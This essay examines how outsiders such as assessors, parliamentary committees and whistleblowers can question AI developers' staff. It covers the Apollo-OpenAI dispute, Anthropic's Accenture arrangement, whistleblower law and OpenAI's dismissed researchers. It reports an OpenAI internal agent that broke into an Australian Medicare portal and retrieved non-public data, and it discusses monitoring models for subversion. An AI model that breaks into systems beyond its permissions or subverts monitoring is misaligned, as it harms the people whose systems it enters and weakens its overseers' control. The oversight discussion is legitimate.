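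OpenAI also pointed out that assessors can ask to meet employees who are not on the list, and that they can use an existing process to get statements from OpenAI about things they learn informally. The value of being able to ask for other employees depends on how often OpenAI agrees. Apollo could let readers judge by publishing how many names it suggested, how many OpenAI accepted and how long each answer took. If OpenAI accepted 19 names out of 20 within two days, the list would matter much less than its critics fear, at least for employees whom Apollo already knows to ask for.

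The last reply was that OpenAI expects to deepen these relationships over time. Transluce's agreement gives this some support. The two organisations intend their follow-on assessment in early 2027 to cover more models, deeper access to the alignment tests, and information on how test results affect decisions to release a model. Information on release decisions would bring an outsider closer to the company's own conduct, which none of the first four assessments examines directly. For now it is a shared intention, and OpenAI could drop it with little consequence.

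### The dispute in December

Less than three weeks after the announcement, Apollo and OpenAI were arguing in public. In a social media post quoted by EconoTimes, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote that OpenAI treated the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". Infobae reports that outside experts told TechCrunch such a limit would prevent Apollo from credibly judging whether OpenAI's systems follow their creators' goals.

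Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access the company planned to give. He said evaluators had the company's largest training run so far, along with transcripts, monitors and contact with staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. He was also disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence decisions while talks continued.

Neither man identified a specific request that OpenAI had refused, and OpenAI did not specify what was inaccurate in Meinke's statement. Their accounts may be partly compatible. Chen described initial access, and OpenAI had always planned Apollo's work in two stages. Meinke described what he took to be OpenAI's position on the entire scope. If OpenAI opens up evaluations and internal use in the second stage, Meinke's complaint will have been premature, or perhaps it will have helped secure that access. If it does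 not, Apollo will have to rely mostly on evidence about how OpenAI trained one of its models to judge whether models attempted subversion during internal use.

A narrow scope also limits whom Apollo can meet. If the assessment covers only the reinforcement learning of one model, OpenAI can reasonably refuse to let Apollo meet the staff who handle alerts from agents in daily use, because they had nothing to do with that training. OpenAI could therefore approve everyone relevant to that scope and still leave Apollo unable to talk to most of the people it needs.

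In a memo that Infobae describes, Nightingale's researchers judged Apollo's access insufficient for what it has to verify and predicted that Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion. Such a report would resemble a financial auditor's disclaimer of opinion, though OpenAI might face only a few days of bad headlines.

The dispute is some evidence that Apollo's right to discuss its limits is real, since its head of research criticised OpenAI while Apollo still depended on the company for access. Chen's irritation is evidence that using the right can lose an assessor goodwill. The other three assessors did not respond to TechCrunch or declined to comment, although Transluce had said at the outset that its access was not comparable to an employee's. An assessor that hopes for a second, broader engagement in a few months has a reason to keep quiet.

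### Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture

Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, and Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, according to Tom's Guide. Anthropic will fund Accenture's assessment directly. It is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money.

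The promise that assessors may speak with staff is broader than anything OpenAI has given Apollo in writing, but much less specific. It leaves open who picks the interviewees, whether a manager may attend, and what Accenture may publish from a conversation. Anthropic could settle part of this by letting employees share confidential information with Accenture's assessors, as it said it would for METR's investigation of its security incidents.

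The main objection to Accenture is that it has the kind of commercial tie the evaluators' open letter opposed. The two companies announced a partnership in December 2025 and run a joint business group, so Accenture could lose other business as well as the assessment work if it reported an unwelcome finding.

The partnership could also affect what staff are willing to say. An Anthropic engineer who tells an assessor about a skipped check might wonder whether the assessor's colleagues work with her managers on the joint business. Accenture could reduce this worry by keeping Faculty's assessors separate from the business group and promising employees in writing that nothing they say will be passed to that group, though employees would have to trust Accenture to keep its word.

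In Accenture's favour, a large consulting firm can afford strong security and is used to keeping clients' secrets, which are two of the things developers worry about most when they let in small nonprofits. Nonprofits, too, have reasons to be gentle, since METR admits that its need for good relations with developers shaped some of its choices. A nonprofit that took no money from Anthropic would avoid direct financial pressure, but it would still need Anthropic to invite it back.

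METR's recent assessment of Claude Opus 5.5 shows how much influence a developer can have without paying. METR worked under an unpaid agreement and approved the final text, but Anthropic could review and edit the summary. The summary covered the model's ability to speed up AI research but not its alignment.

A developer may find it easier to let a business partner talk to anyone on its staff than to let a likely critic do so. Accenture could then hear more from Anthropic's engineers than Apollo hears from OpenAI's, but readers would have more reason to doubt that Accenture had reported everything it heard.

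## Parliamentary inquiries and the choice of witness

Unlike an embedded assessor, a parliamentary committee doesn't need a contract with the developer, and in many countries it can order people to attend. Even so, OpenAI chose the witness when Australian politicians wanted to know in October 2026 why one of its AI agents had broken into a government website and why the government had heard about it so late. The witness was a senior executive who could promise that the company would do better, but he seems to have known some of the facts only second-hand.

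### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, was researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI later told Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, that it had found no evidence that the agent read patient records or personal information.

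The breach happened on 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia), and OpenAI emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 84 days later according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). OpenAI apparently didn't know about the breach for roughly the first 55 days. In a review that followed the attack on Hugging Face, its security team looked at old training and test runs and had documented the breach by 12 August. At least another 29 days passed before OpenAI sent the email.

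The five-paragraph email went to an address where the public can report security flaws. Services Australia checked that inbox once a day, and its staff opened the email on 11 September. The news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email was sent. Earlier in September, Sam Altman had met the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, who said that Altman did not mention the breach. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologised both for the access and for how the company had responded.

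### Two committees and one witness

Two parliamentary inquiries were already looking at AI. A Senate committee led by the Greens was examining how AI and data centres affect communities, industries, water and energy. It wrote to Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asking them to appear in Canberra on 1 October. Neither company took part. OpenAI said the invitation came too late to arrange for its executives to appear, and a person familiar with the matter gave the same reason for Anthropic, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI will not attend Australian senate AI hearing on October 1* (2026).

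The other inquiry was by a joint select committee on AI, which both houses had set up on 20 August (Webb, Newcomb and colleagues, *From patchwork to playbook*, 2026). OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, flew from the United States to appear before the committee in Sydney on 6 October. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pledges Task Force After Hacking Of Australia Government Website* describes his appearance as the company's response to the request for Altman.

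Accounts differ on whether Altman also turned down the Sydney hearing. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that he declined and sent Kwon instead. But *Altman and Amodei will skip Australia's Senate inquiry on AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the joint committee, unlike the Senate one, had not asked for either chief executive.

Less than a week's notice is a fair reason to miss one hearing, and OpenAI had already lodged a submission with the joint committee, which was examining AI as a whole. But OpenAI still ended up choosing both its witness and the committee that heard him, and no witness appeared before the senators who had requested one by name.

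### What Kwon could explain

A committee of 12 MPs and senators questioned Kwon about the breach. The table lists five of the subjects they raised and the people who would know the answers first-hand.

| Question | Kwon's answer | Who would know first-hand |
|---|---|---|
| Why did OpenAI wait? | It wanted more of the facts first | Whoever decided to wait |
| Why did it write to a general inbox? | He thought people saw the matter as a technical one | The staff who chose the address |
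| Did AI help to write the email? | He didn't think so, but would check | The staff who wrote it |
| Would Australia have found the breach without the email? | He agreed that it might not have | Services Australia's security staff |
| What will OpenAI do next time? | Notify those affected at once, even with partial information | Kwon, or another executive with the authority to decide |

An executive was the right witness for the last question, because a security engineer can't commit the company to anything. Kwon's promise was also easy to test. He told the committee that the week before, OpenAI had alerted the New South Wales government to another hack within 48 hours.

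He said OpenAI delayed because it "wanted to understand more of the facts" before it spoke to those affected, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). The company's blog post gave a similar reason, so this was presumably its agreed position. That explanation leaves out what OpenAI learned between 12 August and 10 September that it had needed to know before writing. If it learned very little, it could have sent much the same five paragraphs in August. The people who investigated the breach could say which day they knew enough.

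Kwon had the least direct knowledge about the choice of inbox, because he was guessing at what other people had in mind. "I think people were thinking about this as a technical situation", he said in a report carried by KBC, Kenya's public broadcaster, adding that they had wanted to contact their technical counterparts.

The guess is plausible, because a researcher who finds a flaw in somebody else's server normally writes to the address that exists for such reports, and OpenAI headed its email as a notice of a "security vulnerability". But OpenAI was also reporting that its own software had already used the flaw to take files, which an outside researcher would not usually have to report. The person who chose the address could have told the committee whether she had considered that difference, whether a colleague had suggested phoning a minister's office, and who approved the email.

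Aaron Violi, the opposition's technology spokesman, asked whether employees had used AI to draft the notice. A few days after Kwon answered, Guardian Australia reported that OpenAI's legal and security teams had used AI for parts of it, including word choice and formatting. Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, which relays the Guardian's story in Romanian, adds that people checked the final version and sent it themselves.

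This does not prove that Kwon misled anyone, because he had hedged and the story rests on an unnamed source. Whether a chatbot tidied the wording is also a minor matter. But Kwon, who had crossed the Pacific to explain the email, could not answer Violi's question, though anyone who had worked on the email could have answered it in a sentence.

The story also mentioned the legal team, which Kwon's account had left out. If the legal team helped to write the email, somebody besides the engineers had considered how to tell Australia. This doesn't contradict his explanation, since lawyers check many routine notices, but a committee could usefully ask what the lawyers advised about timing and whom to tell. OpenAI might refuse to answer on the ground that legal advice is confidential.

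Written follow-up is the usual remedy when a witness doesn't know something, and Kwon offered more detailed answers later to technical questions. This works well for facts like the drafting tool or the date of a meeting, but badly for finding out whether anybody had argued for telling Australia sooner, because the company writes the reply and can leave the argument out. OpenAI's internal messages from those 29 days would probably be better evidence than either Kwon's testimony or a written answer.

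Altman did not mention the breach when he met Marles on 1 September, nearly three weeks after the security team had documented it. Security staff could say how far up the company they had reported it by then, but Altman himself would have to be asked whether he knew. A right to question ordinary staff would therefore not have replaced the senators' request to hear from him.

Anthropic sent a witness who was closer to the work. Dave Orr, its head of safeguards, said the company had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no unauthorised access to Australian government systems. He also said it would have reported any breach "within a matter of days or sooner", which Pearlman took as a dig at OpenAI. The finding of no unauthorised access depends on how good the search was, and an earlier Anthropic review of its test sessions had missed a set of them. To rely on Orr's answer, a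 committee would need to ask whoever designed the search what it could have missed.

### Whether anybody asked for the staff

In their reports of the hearing, Information Age, KBC and Pearlman mention no request from the committee to hear from the people who found the breach or wrote the email. The committee had a lot else to cover that week, including copyright. Towards the end of Kwon's evidence, an opposition MP, Andrew Hastie, asked him for a 60-second "elevator pitch" on the benefits of AI. The committee was due to report by 30 November.

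The prime minister's department led the government's own rapid review, with several security and AI bodies and Services Australia itself, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). On 10 November ministers released 18 recommendations and accepted them all, but they withheld the findings and the report. Officials may therefore have spoken to OpenAI's security staff without the public knowing. Ministers did state that "the disclosure was inadequate", which was already clear from the dates.

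Police could have looked for the same people. But the Australian Federal Police told a parliamentary inquiry that they had not opened an investigation, because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

The public learned much more about how Australian officials had handled the email. On 23 November the minister for government services, Katy Gallagher, tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages after a request from Senator Fatima Payman. Information Age used these to report that the email arrived at 2.42 am on 10 September, that the security team got to it at 2.12 pm the next day, and that the agency's chief information security officer gave other executives "an initial heads-up" on 14 September. The same timeline has no entry for anything OpenAI did between 12 August and 10 September.

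One could reply that the government didn't need to know more, because it had decided to consider mandatory, time-bound reporting, and a legal deadline would apply no matter who had chosen the inbox. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that both companies told the joint committee they would welcome such a law and acknowledged that notifying anyone was currently up to them.

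But the right remedy depends partly on why the staff waited. If a manager had stopped the security team from writing to Canberra in August, Australia would have reason to let employees report without going through their managers. If nobody on the team knew whom to call, a list of contacts would help more. A deadline would probably run from when the company becomes aware of an incident, and only the staff who handle incidents can say when that was.

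The government's planned 2027 legislation may not help with this. Ministers want a regulator that can impose penalties and are considering six obligations on developers, including allowing independent evaluation of models. None of the six mentions questioning staff. One recommendation, however, suggests protecting disclosures that "AI developers and others" make about incidents and near misses, and "others" might include an individual engineer.

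OpenAI has meanwhile promised its own task force, with independent Australian members, to work on notification and coordination with the government. If OpenAI allowed it, those members would be well placed to ask the staff what happened in August and September.

### The power to summon, and its limits

Committees of the Australian Parliament can usually summon witnesses and demand documents, but they normally begin with an invitation, as the Senate committee did. Anyone who ignores a summons may be in contempt of Parliament. Under the Parliamentary Privileges Act 1987, either house can punish contempt by imprisoning a person for up to six months, or by fining a person up to A$5,000 and a company up to A$25,000. The maximum company fine equals about 50 minutes of OpenAI's spending on reviewing old runs for incidents, which OpenAI says is more than US$500,000 a day.

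A summons also has little force outside the country. The committee could not have compelled Altman or a security engineer in California to attend. It could summon employees in Australia, where Anthropic, for example, has executives, but an executive there may know no more than Kwon did about a decision made in San Francisco.

Committees therefore depend on embarrassment to get evidence from people abroad. The joint committee had some of this leverage in October, because Kwon had come to rebuild trust and OpenAI is involved in building a large data centre near Sydney. If the committee had asked him in public to let it question the person who chose the inbox by video, he would have found it hard to refuse.

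Organisations have long chosen their own witnesses, and the British government has written a version of this practice into its rules for civil servants. Under the Osmotherly Rules, named after the official who wrote the 1980 edition, civil servants give evidence to parliamentary committees on behalf of their ministers. A committee can ask for an official by name, and the minister is expected to agree but makes the final decision. Parliament has never accepted the rules as binding on its committees.

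The reasoning is that a junior official should not have to answer in public for her superiors' decisions. This applies fairly well to an AI developer. If OpenAI's managers had told a security analyst to use the public inbox, it would be unfair for 12 politicians to berate her for it on camera, and she would have good reason to fear for her job.

However, this reasoning only concerns blame. An analyst can describe what she found on 12 August and whom she told without having to defend what the company did next. The British arrangement also assumes that somebody more senior will answer for the decision, since a minister sits in Parliament and can lose office over a bad answer. Altman has no such duty to the Australian Parliament. If a company keeps its junior staff away and its chief executive doesn't attend either, the committee doesn't get the facts and can't question the person responsible.

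Even in its own country, a legislature can enforce a summons only if it is willing to punish people who ignore it. In 2018 a House of Commons committee investigating disinformation wanted to question Dominic Cummings, who had run the Vote Leave campaign in the Brexit referendum. He refused to attend, then ignored an order from the House to agree to a date. In March 2019 the Committee of Privileges found him in contempt, and in April the House formally admonished him. He paid no fine, never gave the evidence, and became the prime minister's chief adviser that July.

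Cummings had run his campaign and lived in London. A committee that could not get him to attend would have little hope of compelling a reluctant engineer on another continent. Ordinary employees might be more willing than he was, though, because they can show their employer the summons as an excuse for talking.

### When a former employee testifies

In autumn 2021 a US Senate subcommittee heard from both kinds of witness within a week. On 30 September it questioned Antigone Davis, Facebook's global head of safety, about Instagram's effects on teenagers. On 5 October it questioned Frances Haugen, a former product manager who had copied thousands of pages of internal research and messages before leaving the company.

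Haugen could describe what Facebook's own researchers had found, and the senators could check her account against the documents. Facebook replied that she had worked there for less than two years, had managed nobody, and had never attended a meeting where top executives made decisions. It also pointed out that she had told the senators several times she had not worked on the subjects they were asking about.

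The reply had some merit. Haugen could give good evidence of what the company's researchers knew, but she could not say first-hand why its leaders had acted as they did. The senators needed Davis or somebody above her to explain that. Kwon, by contrast, could speak for OpenAI's leaders but had to guess what its staff were thinking.

Much of the value of Haugen's evidence came from the documents. Without them, the senators would have had to choose between a former employee's word and Facebook's. Her case is also another example of an employee initiating contact, so the Senate did not have to work out which of the company's tens of thousands of employees to call. Committees can't count on such a witness coming forward, especially if she would need legal protection to speak.

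### Public hearings and private interviews

A public hearing puts an executive's promises on the record, so anyone can compare what he said with what comes out later. Guardian Australia's story about the email was embarrassing because Kwon had answered Violi's question in public. The Senate committee's chair, Sarah Hanson-Young, had this in mind when she said, in Stan's account, "This can't all be done behind closed doors".

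Public hearings are a poor way to question ordinary staff. Committee members take turns and have other subjects to raise, so nobody spends an hour going through the events of a single week. An engineer testifying on live video would probably rehearse with the company's lawyers and say as little as she could. A politician who wanted a clip for the evening news might blame her for somebody else's decision.

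Private interviews by a committee's investigators would avoid much of this. An investigator could talk separately to the analyst who found the breach and the lawyer who read the draft, and compare their accounts. Australian committees can already take evidence in private, but their staffs are small and might have to borrow a security expert to understand the replies.

The public would then have to trust the committee's summary, and politicians leak. Leaving out names would not hide the interviewees from OpenAI, which would know whom it had put on the call. The investigators could make it harder to tell who said what by speaking to everyone who handled the breach, including people with little to tell them.

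The two methods work best when the staff are questioned first. If an investigator had spoken in the last week of September to the people who wrote the email, the committee would probably have known before the hearing whether they had used AI and what part the lawyers had played. Knowing the dates, it could then have asked Kwon why the company had waited, and he would have had to do more than apologise. The hearing came 12 days after the first press reports on 24 September 2026, which is tight but enough time for a few video calls if OpenAI had agreed to them.

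British MPs have since looked at what permanent powers the state would need. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps in Britain's rules on AI, including whistleblower protection, the lack of statutory powers to access models, and weak independent checking of safety claims. None of the ten headings mentions access to a developer's staff. A regulator with the power to question employees could do so after every serious incident, while a committee has to wait for a scandal and then find time for it. A country could also make interviews a condition of selling AI services there, which would reach staff abroad much better than a summons.

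Committees in the United States are in the best position to call OpenAI and Anthropic staff, because most of them live there. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes incoming committee chairs promising investigations of AI companies. Senator Ed Markey, replying to a suggestion of "televised trials" of technology executives, joked that they would have to plant new forests for all the subpoenas. Televised hearings would get large audiences, but a subpoena for a private interview with a security analyst would probably produce more information.

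## Employees who speak to outsiders, and the law that protects them

An engineer who receives a subpoena can tell her employer she had to talk, but one who answers an auditor's questions can't, and may not know which answers could get her fired. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers after investigating their contact with an outsider.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact for METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Balesni said he had worked on OpenAI's own investigation, and Wang had campaigned for the industry to slow down. The Wall Street Journal reconstructed the dismissals in an article that Hindustan Times carried as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

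On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's model Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but its thinking less visible. Within weeks OpenAI was looking for the source of the leak. Its security team called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Balesni said the investigators named Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, as the suspected leaker. They found that some of the researchers had turned on disappearing messages for their chats with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. A week later OpenAI summoned all three to separate meetings at 2 p.m. and dismissed them.

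The two sides agree on most of these events but not on the reason for the dismissals. OpenAI's research leaders wrote that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". They added that the investigation had found a significant breach of trust that went beyond anything in the researchers' public letter, according to the full text in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). OpenAI told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluation group (KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026)). OpenAI has not said publicly what information it believes they mishandled.

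All three say they never shared confidential information outside the company and never received a written explanation. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, and added that "talking to METR was my job". Balesni wrote that the company told him in his exit call that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations.

Balesni had proposed that companies agree not to build models whose reasoning humans can't read. He says he showed the proposal to Greenblatt only after OpenAI authorised him to discuss it. In their letter, the researchers say he took care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

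Wang's case is different. She says OpenAI told her the reason was her repeated access to an executive's email. By her account, she had asked the company nearly a year earlier to remove that access, then opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. OpenAI told the Journal it had no problem with the access itself. Greenblatt denies giving The Information anything confidential.

The timing partly supports OpenAI, because the investigation followed a press report about one of its most closely guarded designs. OpenAI also told the Journal that using Signal was unapproved but not the sole reason for the dismissals. But the three had been criticising the company's direction, and Korbak had complained internally that METR would not get enough access. Employee privacy could explain why OpenAI told the public so little, but not why it told the three so little, if their account is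 right.

Twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives asked OpenAI to explain by 13 November what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*). Specific answers would settle most of the dispute.

Korbak and Balesni both said that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outsiders. Even an employee who believed OpenAI completely might avoid METR, because she can't tell which conversation broke the rules. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, quotes the three researchers asking the company to explain how staff may work with outside safety groups, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are".

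Korbak communicated with Greenblatt partly on OpenAI's Slack and partly on Signal. If the investigation had included an approved private channel, he would have had less reason to use Signal, and the company would have had one fewer complaint. A right to interview staff could include such a channel.

Anthropic has drawn one of the lines that the letter asked for. Under its rule, employees should share information with METR except in certain categories, such as model architectures (the models' internal designs). This is much easier to follow than a general warning about sensitive information. But Balesni and Korbak feared that new architectures would hide a model's reasoning from the people monitoring it. An Anthropic researcher with the same worry would have to withhold the details that an assessor needed to judge whether the worry was justified.

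### What changed after 2024

In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who was leaving OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, which would have barred him from criticising the company. He risked losing nearly $2 million in equity he had already earned, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

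In June that year, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They objected to broad confidentiality agreements and pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

In April 2024 OpenAI fired two other safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner says the leak was a pretext and that OpenAI fired him for taking security concerns to the board, as thezvi recounts. If so, even reporting internally did not protect him from dismissal.

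An investigation into Sam Altman's conduct ended in March 2024 with his return to OpenAI's board. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* cites a Washington Post report that the investigation gave employees no way to share information confidentially. The investigators may have reached the right conclusion, but anyone with damaging information had to consider that Altman was already back in charge. Staff would be in much the same position if their interviews with an auditor were not private.

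Companies have since become somewhat more open about their internal channels. AIWI, a nonprofit that campaigns to protect AI employees, acknowledges that OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns after the outcry over its non-disparagement terms. In mid-2025, five of the six companies in AIWI's campaign still published no such policy, according to *Call on AI companies*. That November, Google DeepMind still had no public policy of its own, though Google's code of conduct promised no retaliation and covered its extended workforce, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025).

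These changes do little for an auditor. A former employee with no non-disparagement agreement may publicly call the company reckless, but a confidentiality agreement can still stop her from telling an auditor facts that would be much more useful than her opinion, such as which monitor was off and for how long.

### Whether the law protects what employees tell an auditor

The Whistleblowing International Network's *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* divides possible recipients of a disclosure into the employer, government bodies and the public, which includes any other outsider. A confidential talk with a private auditor therefore counts as a disclosure to the public, as a call to a newspaper would, even if the auditor has signed a confidentiality agreement with the company and is working in its office.

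California's law matters most because OpenAI and Anthropic are based there. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, the state's general whistleblower law, Labor Code section 1102.5, covers employees who report a violation of the law to a government agency or within the company. It doesn't cover employees who report to an outside auditor instead, or whose concerns are about something legal.

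SB 53 adds protection specific to AI safety, but only for employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety researcher would qualify, but an infrastructure engineer who noticed a skipped check might not, and a contractor who labels data would not.

A protected employee may report a serious danger from a "catastrophic" risk, which Sayidali and colleagues summarise as more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. She may also report a violation of SB 53 itself, which could be more useful because the law requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks. If a developer skipped a check it had promised in its framework, she could report that without showing that the omission created a catastrophic risk.

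SB 53 protects an employee only if she reports to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above her, or a colleague with the authority to investigate, so speaking to a private auditor is not covered. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and brief senior officers and directors on the reports every quarter.

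The EU's Whistleblower Directive covers more people, including contractors and former staff, and under the AI Act it also protects those who report breaches of that Act. Workers may report to the employer's internal channel or to a public authority. The AI Office, which enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models, has an online tool that accepts anonymous reports. The directive protects workers who go public only in limited circumstances, such as when there is an imminent danger or an earlier report led to no action.

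The directive lets a company have an outside party run its internal reporting channel, and the preamble mentions auditors as possible operators. A developer could therefore appoint an assessor to receive reports, and staff in the EU who told the assessor about a breach would be using a protected channel. One drawback is that the assessor would be running part of the system it was supposed to assess. It would also have to pass on enough of each report for the company to act.

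In the US, the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). They could report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if no one had broken the law. Sayidali and colleagues, who support the bill, consider this much broader than SB 53.

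The bill protects reports to regulators, law enforcement and Congress, and to people at the company with authority to supervise or investigate. An employee might argue that an auditor the company hired counts as one of those people. The argument would be weaker for METR, which often works unpaid, and few employees would want to be the first to test it in court.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 and tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending on 5 November. In June he and Senator Chris Coons had proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. If Grassley's bill has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

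The bill offers no rewards for reporting, which may limit its effect. The fraud cases that Dyck and colleagues studied suggest that rewards do more to encourage employees to come forward than a ban on retaliation does.

Congress could also replace the state laws. A separate proposal, the FRONTIER Act, would require frontier developers to submit to review by independent verification organisations. Representative Lori Trahan co-wrote the draft the act came from, and her office says the act would move the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois to the federal level, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). If the federal version protected fewer disclosures, Californian staff could lose some of the protection they have now.

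New York's general labour law already protects employees who report a substantial and specific danger, even if it breaks no law, but only when they report it to a supervisor or a public body. Illinois comes closest to covering reports to an auditor. Since 2025, its Whistleblower Act has protected reports to a supervisor at an organisation that has a contract with the employer, if that supervisor tells the employer about the report. An audit firm has such a contract. But this won't reassure an employee who wants a private interview, because it protects her only if her employer hears about her report.

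| | Who is protected | Protected recipients | Does this include a private auditor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, section 1102.5 | Employees | Government agencies; people inside the company | No |
| California, SB 53 | Employees who work on critical safety risks | Attorney general; federal authorities; managers; colleagues who can investigate | No |
| EU directive | Workers, contractors, former staff | Internal channel; public authorities; the public in limited cases | Only if the auditor runs the internal channel |
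| Proposed US federal act | Employees, former employees, contractors | Regulators; law enforcement; Congress; people inside the company | Arguable if the company hired the auditor |
| New York labour law | Employees, former employees, some contractors | Supervisors; public bodies | No |
| Illinois Whistleblower Act | Employees | Government agencies; people inside the company; supervisors at contracted organisations | Arguable, if the employer learns of the report |

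xAI's safety framework allows anonymous internal reports and protects reports to government agencies about imminent threats to public safety, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).

These laws leave an employer free to punish an employee for talking to an auditor if the conversation breaks a company rule, though none of them forbids the conversation itself. A developer could largely solve the problem by promising in writing not to punish staff for what they tell an auditor, as long as employees could enforce the promise themselves. Legislators could solve it by adding auditors to the list of recipients the laws cover.

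### What staff know about their reporting channels

A protected channel is useful only if staff know about it and trust it. Much of the available evidence comes from AIWI's interviews with current and former employees of frontier AI companies. *Call on AI companies* reports that many of them didn't know, understand or trust the internal reporting system. One said they were "not well-informed about our company's whistleblowing procedures" and found it uncomfortable to ask. Another expected a formal report to bring subtle, indirect consequences rather than dismissal.

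AIWI is a whistleblower charity that campaigns on the issue, and people who agree to talk to it may well distrust their employers more than their colleagues do. These interviews therefore show that some employees distrust their employers, but not how many.

AIWI has since designed an anonymous survey with Coventry University, open to staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The questions cover what concerns staff could raise, what stops them, how companies evaluate concerns and which channels exist. AIWI plans to publish a report.

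Because such a survey is anonymous, AIWI can't ask for a staff badge to check who is responding. Instead, it includes trivial questions that only an insider could answer and looks for odd patterns in how people complete the form. On its recruitment page, AIWI promises "no metadata collection" but also says that its team monitors metadata on survey completion. The two statements may refer to different data, but they could easily deter a nervous employee from taking the survey.

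An auditor with a full staff list could send every employee the same questions and know what share replied. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) recommends anonymous surveys of this kind, private interviews, and a clear explanation from management of what staff may tell reviewers.

Companies describe their channels more favourably. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) asked developers whether they protect people who report in good faith without being certain of a violation, and four said yes. It also asked whether their policies cover misleading statements to outsiders such as regulators and evaluators, which would matter to an employee who thought her manager had misled METR. But the institute surveyed companies, and their engineers may not have read even a generous policy.

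Two studies from the autumn of 2026 suggest that the silence extends beyond formal channels. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports on a study in which AI workers kept safety concerns to themselves in meetings because they feared for their reputations. *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (University of Manchester, 2026) describes interviews with AI and software engineers in technology, finance, semiconductor manufacturing and research. The engineers readily identified ethical risks, but many lacked the authority, incentives or support to act on them. Perhaps few of these engineers work at frontier developers, where the pressures could be stronger or weaker.

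### How whistleblowing differs from an interview

A whistleblower must notice a problem, decide that it is serious, find somebody to tell and accept the consequences. In an interview, the auditor does most of this. The employee only has to answer questions, and she may not know that her answers matter.

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) examined whistleblowing cases in several industries. Whistleblowing harmed careers in 43% to 57% of them, and four of the 30 whistleblowers received death threats. Only 13% reported anonymously. These cases are well known, so their outcomes were probably worse than average.

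Employees of AI companies may be more cautious. AIWI selected 30 anonymous disclosures from March 2025 to February 2026, more than all the named cases it had documented over nearly a decade (AIWI's *Anonymous Sources*). Of the 30, 16 concerned AI safety. Anonymity protects the person who sends a tip, but an auditor may have no way to ask her follow-up questions.

An employee interviewed by an auditor has some cover that a whistleblower lacks. If the auditor chose her from a staff list and also interviewed 20 of her colleagues, her manager can't infer from the meeting that she had a complaint. She loses most of this cover if she is the only person on her team the auditor asked to see.

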